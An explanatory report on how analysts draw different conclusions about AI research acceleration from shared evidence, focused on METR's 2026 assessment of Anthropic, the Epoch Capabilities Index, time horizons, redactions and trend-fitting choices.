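# How Experts Reach Different Conclusions from the Same Evidence on AI Progress

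## Measures of AI progress and the claims drawn from them

AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve now than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. Estimating it became urgent once AI companies began using their own models to write code and run experiments, because a model that speeds up AI research also lets its successor arrive sooner. Researchers inside and outside the companies study much the same benchmark scores, staff surveys and company figures, but their estimates differ widely.

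In November 2026, experts drew different conclusions from the same report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of that result implied superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no clear bottleneck that would stop AI from building its own successors by then. nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts to which the pseudonymous author still adds. OpenAI's models had gone through a similar speed-up in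 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that rewards a model for working its way to correct answers. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speed-up should not be the same one, arriving late.

The AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the most direct evidence and decide how much of it to publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests the companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though the companies give it access and free usage. Epoch AI, a research group, collects benchmark results and combines them into an index. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research, and wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*.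 Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies how fast AI could improve once AI does the research. Independent critics, including nostalgebraist and Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*), reanalyze what the others release.

### The evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real open-source codebase and a bug report, and the model must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay on automation inside the company, recounts that models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Passing the tests also may not mean that a fix is good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would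 have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote for one version of SWE-bench.

Because individual benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 of them. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

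score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)))

On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 about 73%, and a model at 170 about 88%. Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all of them. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested only on an easy benchmark and the other only on a hard one, the scores of a third model tested on both put the two benchmarks on a common scale.

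The numbers on that scale have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the makers of IQ tests set the average at 100. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere along it. Claims about acceleration depend on this, because "twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points per year. If ten points at the top were a smaller step than ten points lower down, the same data would show less acceleration. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that also covers models it has not released.

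*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's own measure, the time horizon, which has a more tangible unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt them. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that does nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones has a horizon of about two hours, though it may take only ten minutes to do a two-hour task.

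By this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours a year after that. The last figure is by far the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that the task collection had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long people need for them. The same proportional increase in task length may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours,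 though both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One new task was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam finds a similar gap in company records. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

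Staff surveys ask people directly how much AI helps them. They are used to estimate labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work that researchers or engineers get done in a given time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict interpretation, in which a fourfold uplift means the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

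Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. An engineer who builds three dashboards in the time of one has tripled in speed but gained little in value if nobody needed the second and third. In reviewing an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a similar survey of staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought readers could learn little from the results about the level of risk.

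Controlled trials don't rely on self-report. METR has run one in which software developers can use AI on some tasks but not others, so that the difference in working time measures the effect of the tools. By February 2026, developers had grown reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI (METR, 2026). One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If the tasks they hold back are the ones on which AI saves the most time, the trial understates the benefit.

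AI companies also publish counts of their own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers writing code faster and running more experiments, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with those counts. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts the figures into inputs, process and outputs, with an internal ECI among the outputs. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without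 help, and that the heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

Data on compute, the processing power used for training and experiments, help show whether a company is moving faster simply because it bought more chips. Researchers often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

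### Four claims of different strength

AI research acceleration is the least demanding claim that people draw from this evidence, since it requires only a faster pace than in an earlier baseline period. But AI writing most of a company's code is not enough to establish it. If coding is a fifth of the work of producing a better model and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job still takes about 83% of the old time, because the other four fifths take as long as before. The overall speed-up is about 1.2 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, as human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

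AI-driven acceleration is the part of an increase in the pace of progress that comes from using AI in research. Suppose a company's models used to gain ten index points a year and now gain twenty. New staff and chips might account for six of the extra ten points and AI for four. Or a training method that a rival had found earlier might account for all ten, and none of the acceleration would be AI-driven.

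Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Writers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Anthropic applies it to a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet". A company's pace of progress can double entirely because of AI and still not meet this definition, if people choose the research questions and decide which results to trust.

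An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without faster growth in computing power. Models could each design the next with no human help and still not produce an explosion. If the first redesign adds ten points of capability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. If every redesign adds ten points and takes six months, progress is steady rather than accelerating.

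### From scores to forecasts

An argument from test results to a date for superintelligence has five steps, and each step requires a new assumption.

1. Scores. The analyst takes test results as a measure of capability. This assumes that the tests resemble the work in question, here AI research, and that models do not owe their scores to something narrower, such as training aimed at that kind of test.
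2. Trend. The analyst fits a line to the scores and finds that progress has sped up by some factor. The factor depends on a specification, meaning one complete set of choices about data, baseline, scale and form of trend, and the analyst has to assume that these choices are reasonable.
3. Cause. The analyst puts some share of the speed-up down to AI. That takes an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe.
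4. Productivity. The analyst works back from the AI-driven part to the labour uplift that must lie behind it. Here the assumption concerns compute. Where there is a compute bottleneck, so that ideas queue for scarce processing power before anyone can test them, even a very large uplift produces a modest gain in pace.
5. Forecast. The analyst projects the process forward, on the assumption that AI's contribution to research will grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

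Surveys, trials and counts of code provide direct evidence about productivity, without requiring an index of capability. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's eightfold figure for code and derives a more than twofold productivity uplift for individual researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Inferring the pace of progress from such an uplift still requires the assumption about compute, applied in the other direction.

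Readers of METR's study question different steps of the argument. Naam doubts that the scores carry over to real work. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, examines the trend by redrawing METR's chart with other selections of models. nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes the cause. Cotra follows the argument through to a forecast and calls the extrapolation naive. Modest doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each of the five assumptions a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, should give the whole argument a chance of about 59%. If each assumption has an 80% chance, the total falls to about 33%.

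## The 2026 study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani, METR wanted to find out whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. Until then, most of what outsiders knew about this had come from the AI companies.

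It isn't obvious which answer would have suited Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. In an essay of 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and named METR as a suitable outside evaluator to place inside the leading AI companies. Evidence of acceleration helps the case for slowing down, but it also gives governments a reason to step in.

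### How METR did the study

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the study from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of work for one person. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also mentions employee surveys. METR's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes, also lists metrics and compute figures for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

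The dates on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees turned out to be especially useful data, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Outsiders usually have to date a model by its public release, and they have no date at all for a model that was never released. Release dates can also mislead. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, each ten index points better than the last, and has always released them immediately. If it then holds the newest one back for three months, outsiders see a gap of nine months, and the apparent pace drops from 20 points a year to about 13, although the company's actual pace hasn't changed.

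METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it got more access than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. For those models, it relied on scores Anthropic had recorded and on conversations with people who could explain them. METR therefore could not rerun a benchmark to check whether Anthropic had run it in an unusual way, though it might have learned this by asking.

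METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The study therefore has no independent figure for how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether safety work is keeping up. The withdrawal doesn't directly affect the estimate of how fast the models are improving.

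### What METR found

Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade, such as a bug fix that must pass a set of tests. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work, where a good result is harder to define.

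METR called its uncertainty high and would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. Progress that would have taken five years at the old pace would take almost four years at 1.3 times that pace, two and a half years at twice the pace, and twenty months at three times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR says Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. The 1.9 figure comes from one index, while "around twice" is METR's judgement based on everything it saw, including evidence it could not publish, so a mistake in the 1.9 figure would not necessarily change that judgement.

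The 95% confidence interval for the AECI figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Every AECI score is an estimate from a limited number of benchmark results, and an error of a few points in one model's score tilts the line that METR fits through all of them. The acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one. If the new pace is 19 points a year and the old pace appears to be 10, the ratio is 1.9. If the old pace was really 13, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and if it was 7, the ratio rises to about 2.7. Errors of the same size in the old pace can therefore raise the ratio more than they lower it, which may be why METR's interval extends further above its estimate than below it.

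The 95% interval covers only noise in the scores, which alone would probably not move the estimate outside 1.5 to 2.8. This is a weaker claim than such an interval normally suggests, which is that the true value very probably lies inside it. The interval depends on which models METR included and on the assumptions behind the index; under other choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It also doesn't account for the possibility that Anthropic had come to train its models in ways that particularly suit benchmarks, or that the benchmarks have become too saturated to measure the best models well.

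METR said it would not be surprised by values from 1.3 to 3. That range is wider at both ends, as one would expect from a judgement that tries to account for the other problems. Mowshowitz calls this range a confidence interval too, which makes it sound more exact than it is.

On the second question, METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The percentage applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

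Even if the 80% figure is right, it describes AI that mostly helps people do research. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might come soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It published no figures for individual stages of training and no forecasts for future models.

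METR listed reasons it might have underestimated or overestimated the acceleration. The true acceleration could be greater if automation is closer than it appears. It could be smaller if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, or if the company's earlier models were better than their recorded scores, since either would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, including the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

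### Disagreement among people who saw the evidence

Members of the METR team disagreed about the factor of two. They had worked on the same study with the same access, so some of them having seen only the public material can't explain the disagreement.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

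Both may have described their own part of the company accurately. Such people might also never agree on a percentage, because the effects of hiring and AI multiply. Suppose a lab increases its staff by 50%, and AI lets each person run 50% more experiments. The lab now runs 2.25 times as many experiments, an increase of 125%. Hiring alone and AI alone would each have added 50%. The remaining 25 points come from the new people also having AI, and there is no single correct way to divide them between hiring and AI.

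METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. The redacted material might rule out some of the explanations that outsiders have proposed, but it probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the people who have already seen it still disagree.

### The redactions

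Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it alone decided what to remove. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute through better methods, so those estimates bear directly on what Anthropic's researchers and their AI tools have achieved beyond buying more chips. METR added that some redactions are hard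 even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, because if Anthropic has found a more efficient way to train models, even a rough account of where the gains came from could save a competitor months of searching. But the same reason would also apply to much of what an outsider needs to check the study, since the details that explain a speed-up would often help someone copy it.

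METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, wrote in a post that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Brinsa quotes the post from an Associated Press report. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

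A British parliamentary committee then tried to obtain the missing material. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) wrote again the same day to ask for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December, arguing that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee.

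Byrne's argument on this point seems stronger. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn from the details, and sharing a confidential copy would mostly avoid this, although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic's broad agreement with METR is also weaker confirmation than it may sound, because the company can compare the conclusions with the full evidence but also decided which parts others may see.

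Mowshowitz draws a stronger inference from the redactions, reading METR as implying that the AECI argument is only the part of its case it was allowed to publish and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than most of what it could publish. But after seeing all of it, METR still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. The private evidence may have narrowed that range or made METR more confident that the acceleration is real.

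Readers therefore have to decide for themselves how much to rely on METR's judgement. METR chose its own methods and disclosed its conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team just found what it expected. But METR depends on the companies for access, and says that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether it gets access again.

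### Who could see what

Three groups of people now discuss the study, and they have seen different things.

| Evidence | Anthropic staff | METR's team | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI scores, including some for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a chart |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Yes | Yes | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | Yes | Redacted |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Private and public versions | Private and public versions | Public version and a few quotations from the private one |
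| Direct use of unreleased models | Yes | No | No |

The first column describes the company as a whole, but an individual employee may see much less. METR received the private risk report as part of the same investigation, which also produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The dispute over the trend comes closest to an argument about shared evidence. When dprkay redraws METR's chart with a different selection of models, both sides can look at the same points and argue about which ones belong. Even here, the evidence changed over time, so people who disagree about whether Anthropic has sped up may be looking at different charts. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can make a case for one sudden step, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this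 out. Adding the most recent internal model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in a document Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9.

METR and nostalgebraist have different evidence about what caused the acceleration. nostalgebraist, who has only public scores and dates to work from, suggests that Anthropic was late to a training method that OpenAI had already adopted. METR had estimates of algorithmic progress and could ask Anthropic's researchers what had changed. That gives METR's view some extra weight, but it doesn't refute nostalgebraist's explanation, because METR cannot show which piece of evidence counts against it. A critic limited to public evidence therefore cannot confirm or rule out their own explanation.

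The imbalance in access to evidence is greatest for forecasts. Whether acceleration will continue depends heavily on bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Mowshowitz relies on METR's conclusion that there are no clear bottlenecks, but regrets that he cannot see the reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as the work of colleagues and argues from a reading of their report. An outsider who doubts the conclusion might suspect that scarce compute for experiments will soon slow Anthropic down. METR may have seen figures that rule this out or only make it less likely, and the published report would read much the same either way.

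METR loses most of its advantage on the question of whether higher scores mean better work. Its team had not used the unreleased models and, like the public, knew them mainly through their scores. Anthropic's employees had used the models every day, but they were judging their own company's tools, often by how much faster they felt they were working.

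## How the choice of data and trend line changes the result

METR got its factor of 1.9 by comparing two lines fitted to AECI scores. To fit them, an analyst first has to decide which models to include, how to date them, where the comparison period starts, what shape the trend has and how to space hard tasks on the scale. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, which means a year of progress at the new pace equals anywhere from about thirteen months to nearly three years at the old one.

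| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal model | about 1.7 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

### Which models count

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

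To see how the first explanation would work, suppose a company gains 15 points in each of three years, but its score at the end of the second year is measured three points too low. The measured gains are then 27 points over the first two years, or 13.5 a year, and 18 points in the third. The pace appears to have risen by a third when it hasn't changed. If something like this happened at Anthropic, 1.4 is probably nearer the truth than 1.9. But if other companies tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, their scores partly measure the tuning, and the Anthropic-only figure of 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

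The two figures also answer somewhat different questions, because an industry's growth can speed up even when no single company's does. For example, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

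Something similar happens with capability scores, because the best score in the industry at any moment belongs to one company. nostalgebraist separates the public ECI scores by developer and finds that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, with no matching change at Anthropic. Anthropic's scores began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two changes and conclude that the frontier now moves four times as fast.

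Analysts who look only at Anthropic's models must also choose between public and internal ones. nostalgebraist can see the late-2025 change from public scores alone, but those scores also fit the single step at Mythos that Mowshowitz describes.

The slope also depends on which model families are included. Anthropic sells models of several sizes, with Mythos above Opus and Opus above Sonnet. dprkay, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart, made one version with public models only, one with Opus models only, and one with the largest family available at each date. The recent slope is 34.8 points a year with Mythos left out, while the Mythos models have been rising at 27 to 29 points a year. The two slopes can't both continue, because the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's outputs, but doesn't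 think this explains everything.

Two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of one pretrained model. If so, counting both models in a pair gives their date more weight in the trend line without adding much independent evidence.

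### Dates and the baseline

Dating models by public release instead of internal use changes the estimate only if the gap between the two dates changes. If Anthropic released every model exactly two months after its staff got it, every point would move two months to the right and both slopes would stay the same. But if the gap grew from one month to three over a year in which the pace doubled, the measured ratio between the slopes would be about 1.7 instead of 2.

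An analyst who wants to know whether a model sped up later research also has to allow for a delay, because researchers need time to learn to use the model and to train the models they build with it. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in scores. Starting the new trend ten weeks after staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview raises dprkay's slope ratio only from 1.63 to 1.69, so this choice matters less than most of the others.

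The choice of baseline period can matter more. METR acknowledges that its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If a hypothetical company gained 12 points in one year, 6 in the next and 12 in the third, its pace in the third year would be double that of the second, but only a third higher than the average of the first two.

METR's baseline begins close to an earlier acceleration across the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024. Someone who compares the industry's current pace with that of 2022 and 2023 will therefore report a much larger speed-up than someone whose baseline starts in mid-2024, even if they agree about every score.

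### How far apart the hardest tasks are

The index has to place benchmarks on a scale of difficulty, but test scores determine their order more reliably than the distances between them. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 120, 130 and 150, so the second year's gain is twice the first. Stretching or compressing the scale above 130 would change that ratio without changing the models' ranking. If each point above 130 represents only 0.6 times as much progress as a point below it, the second year's gain shrinks to 12 points and the ratio to 1.2. If each represents 1.4 times as much, the gain is 28 points and the ratio is 2.8.

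Brinsa attributes METR's whole range of 1.1 to 2.9 to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and says that, according to METR, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica attributes the range more loosely to differences in how the benchmarks are analysed. If Brinsa is right, the choice of assumption is the most troubling of the choices. Analysts can argue on general grounds for one set of models or dates over another, but the scores give them little basis for choosing between almost no acceleration and almost a tripling.

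The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where the evidence for recent acceleration lies. An explainer titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most benchmarks are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview. This makes the model's score less certain, and reasonable choices of benchmarks can raise or lower it. The explainer adds that few models and tests appear in both the internal and the public data, so the link between the two is weak.

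The conversion between Anthropic's index and Epoch's affected how people first saw Mythos. According to Todd, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, nearly three times the usual pace, while outside analysts put it on trend on Epoch's. A commenter on the essay pointed out that both charts used the same AECI scores, but one of them, by Naam, had converted the scores to Epoch's scale so that readers could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

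### A jump or a lasting change

A sudden improvement and a faster pace can look much the same for several months. An imaginary company's eight models, finished three months apart, score 100, 103, 105, 109, 111, 118, 122 and 126. The table shows the results of fitting three kinds of trend to these scores by least squares, the usual method, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the trend and the scores. One trend has a jump between the fifth and sixth models, and another has a bend at the fifth.

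| Trend | Points a year, before and after | Typical miss, in points | Projection one year after the last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15.1 throughout | 1.3 | 140 |
| One jump of 4.4 points | 12.0 and 12.0 | 0.6 | 137 |
| Bend | 12.0 and 19.8 | 0.7 | 146 |

The straight line fits worst. The jump and the bend fit almost equally well, but the jump implies that the pace hasn't changed, while the bend implies that it has risen by about 66%. Their projections differ by more than nine points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The next score would help a good deal in choosing between them, since the jump predicts about 128 three months later and the bend about 132.

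Anthropic used METR's newest data points to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of slope. After a jump alone, later models should have followed a line parallel to the old one but higher. The results for the unreleased models instead suggested that the slope had changed.

A trend can also jump and change slope at the same time. Fitting separate lines to the first five and last three invented scores reduces the typical miss to 0.3 points. The trend now jumps by four points and its slope rises from 11.2 to 16 points a year, an increase of only 43%. With the bend, a steeper slope had to account for all of the later gains. Here the jump, which need not happen again, accounts for some of them, and the projection falls from 146 to 142.

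dprkay does the same with the real scores. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches them "quite well" once the Sonnet models are left out. This still leaves a substantial acceleration, and dprkay agrees that METR's data contradict a jump alone. dprkay's best guess combines the two figures, with a pace of roughly 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and a more recent rise to about twice.

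That guess is consistent with METR's conclusion about October, but it implies that a single recent slope averages over a pace that was still rising. The guess also rests on few data points. In the invented example, the new slope depends on three scores. If the last score were 124 instead of 126, the pace after the jump would be 12 points a year, barely faster than before, and if it were 128, the pace would be 20. dprkay concedes that the apparent pattern in the AECI could be noise that happens to match what people already expected. The index may also tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark designers write harder tests as models improve.

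A more complicated trend always fits past scores at least as well as a simpler one that it includes as a special case, so a closer fit is not enough reason to prefer it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore uses cross-validation, fitting each candidate curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. It tested four measures of capability, including ECI scores going back to March 2022. For three of them, the best description used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. That analysis concerns the change in 2024, but it makes dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope seem less contrived.

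### The parallel dispute over time horizons

Time-horizon charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. In January 2026 it released version 1.1 of the measure, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the current growth rate in that version at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

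Even the date of the change is uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits two straight line segments to the data and finds that the faster one began in February or March 2024. Epoch AI puts the break in October 2024 and estimates an acceleration of 40%, whereas an increase from threefold to tenfold growth would mean that the rate roughly doubled. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The first fit therefore dates the acceleration to about half a year before reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI's dates it to just after, so the choice of fit affects how plausible it is that reasoning models caused it.

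*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR assumes a logistic curve relating task length to success and mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. On this account, a new model that solves even one more task will probably land near the trend. The author could reproduce much of METR's result from overall accuracy alone. This is a good reason not to be impressed by how straight the line is, but it doesn't explain how steep the line is, which still depends on how many more tasks each model solves and how soon it is released.

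The main dispute is whether the horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Going from an eight-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings. That would take 44 months if each doubling took 5.5 months, or 32 months if each took four. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, all eight would take about 23 months. On that assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

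An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because a scale based on human working time has to run out if AI can eventually do tasks that no human could do in any amount of time. A commenter on Todd's essay accepts this but notes that it doesn't establish when the scale will run out, and that an infinite horizon may reflect the measurement more than AI's skill. Fithian's finding that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard supports the second point, since a trend may curve upward partly because it has reached a range where those increases are easier.

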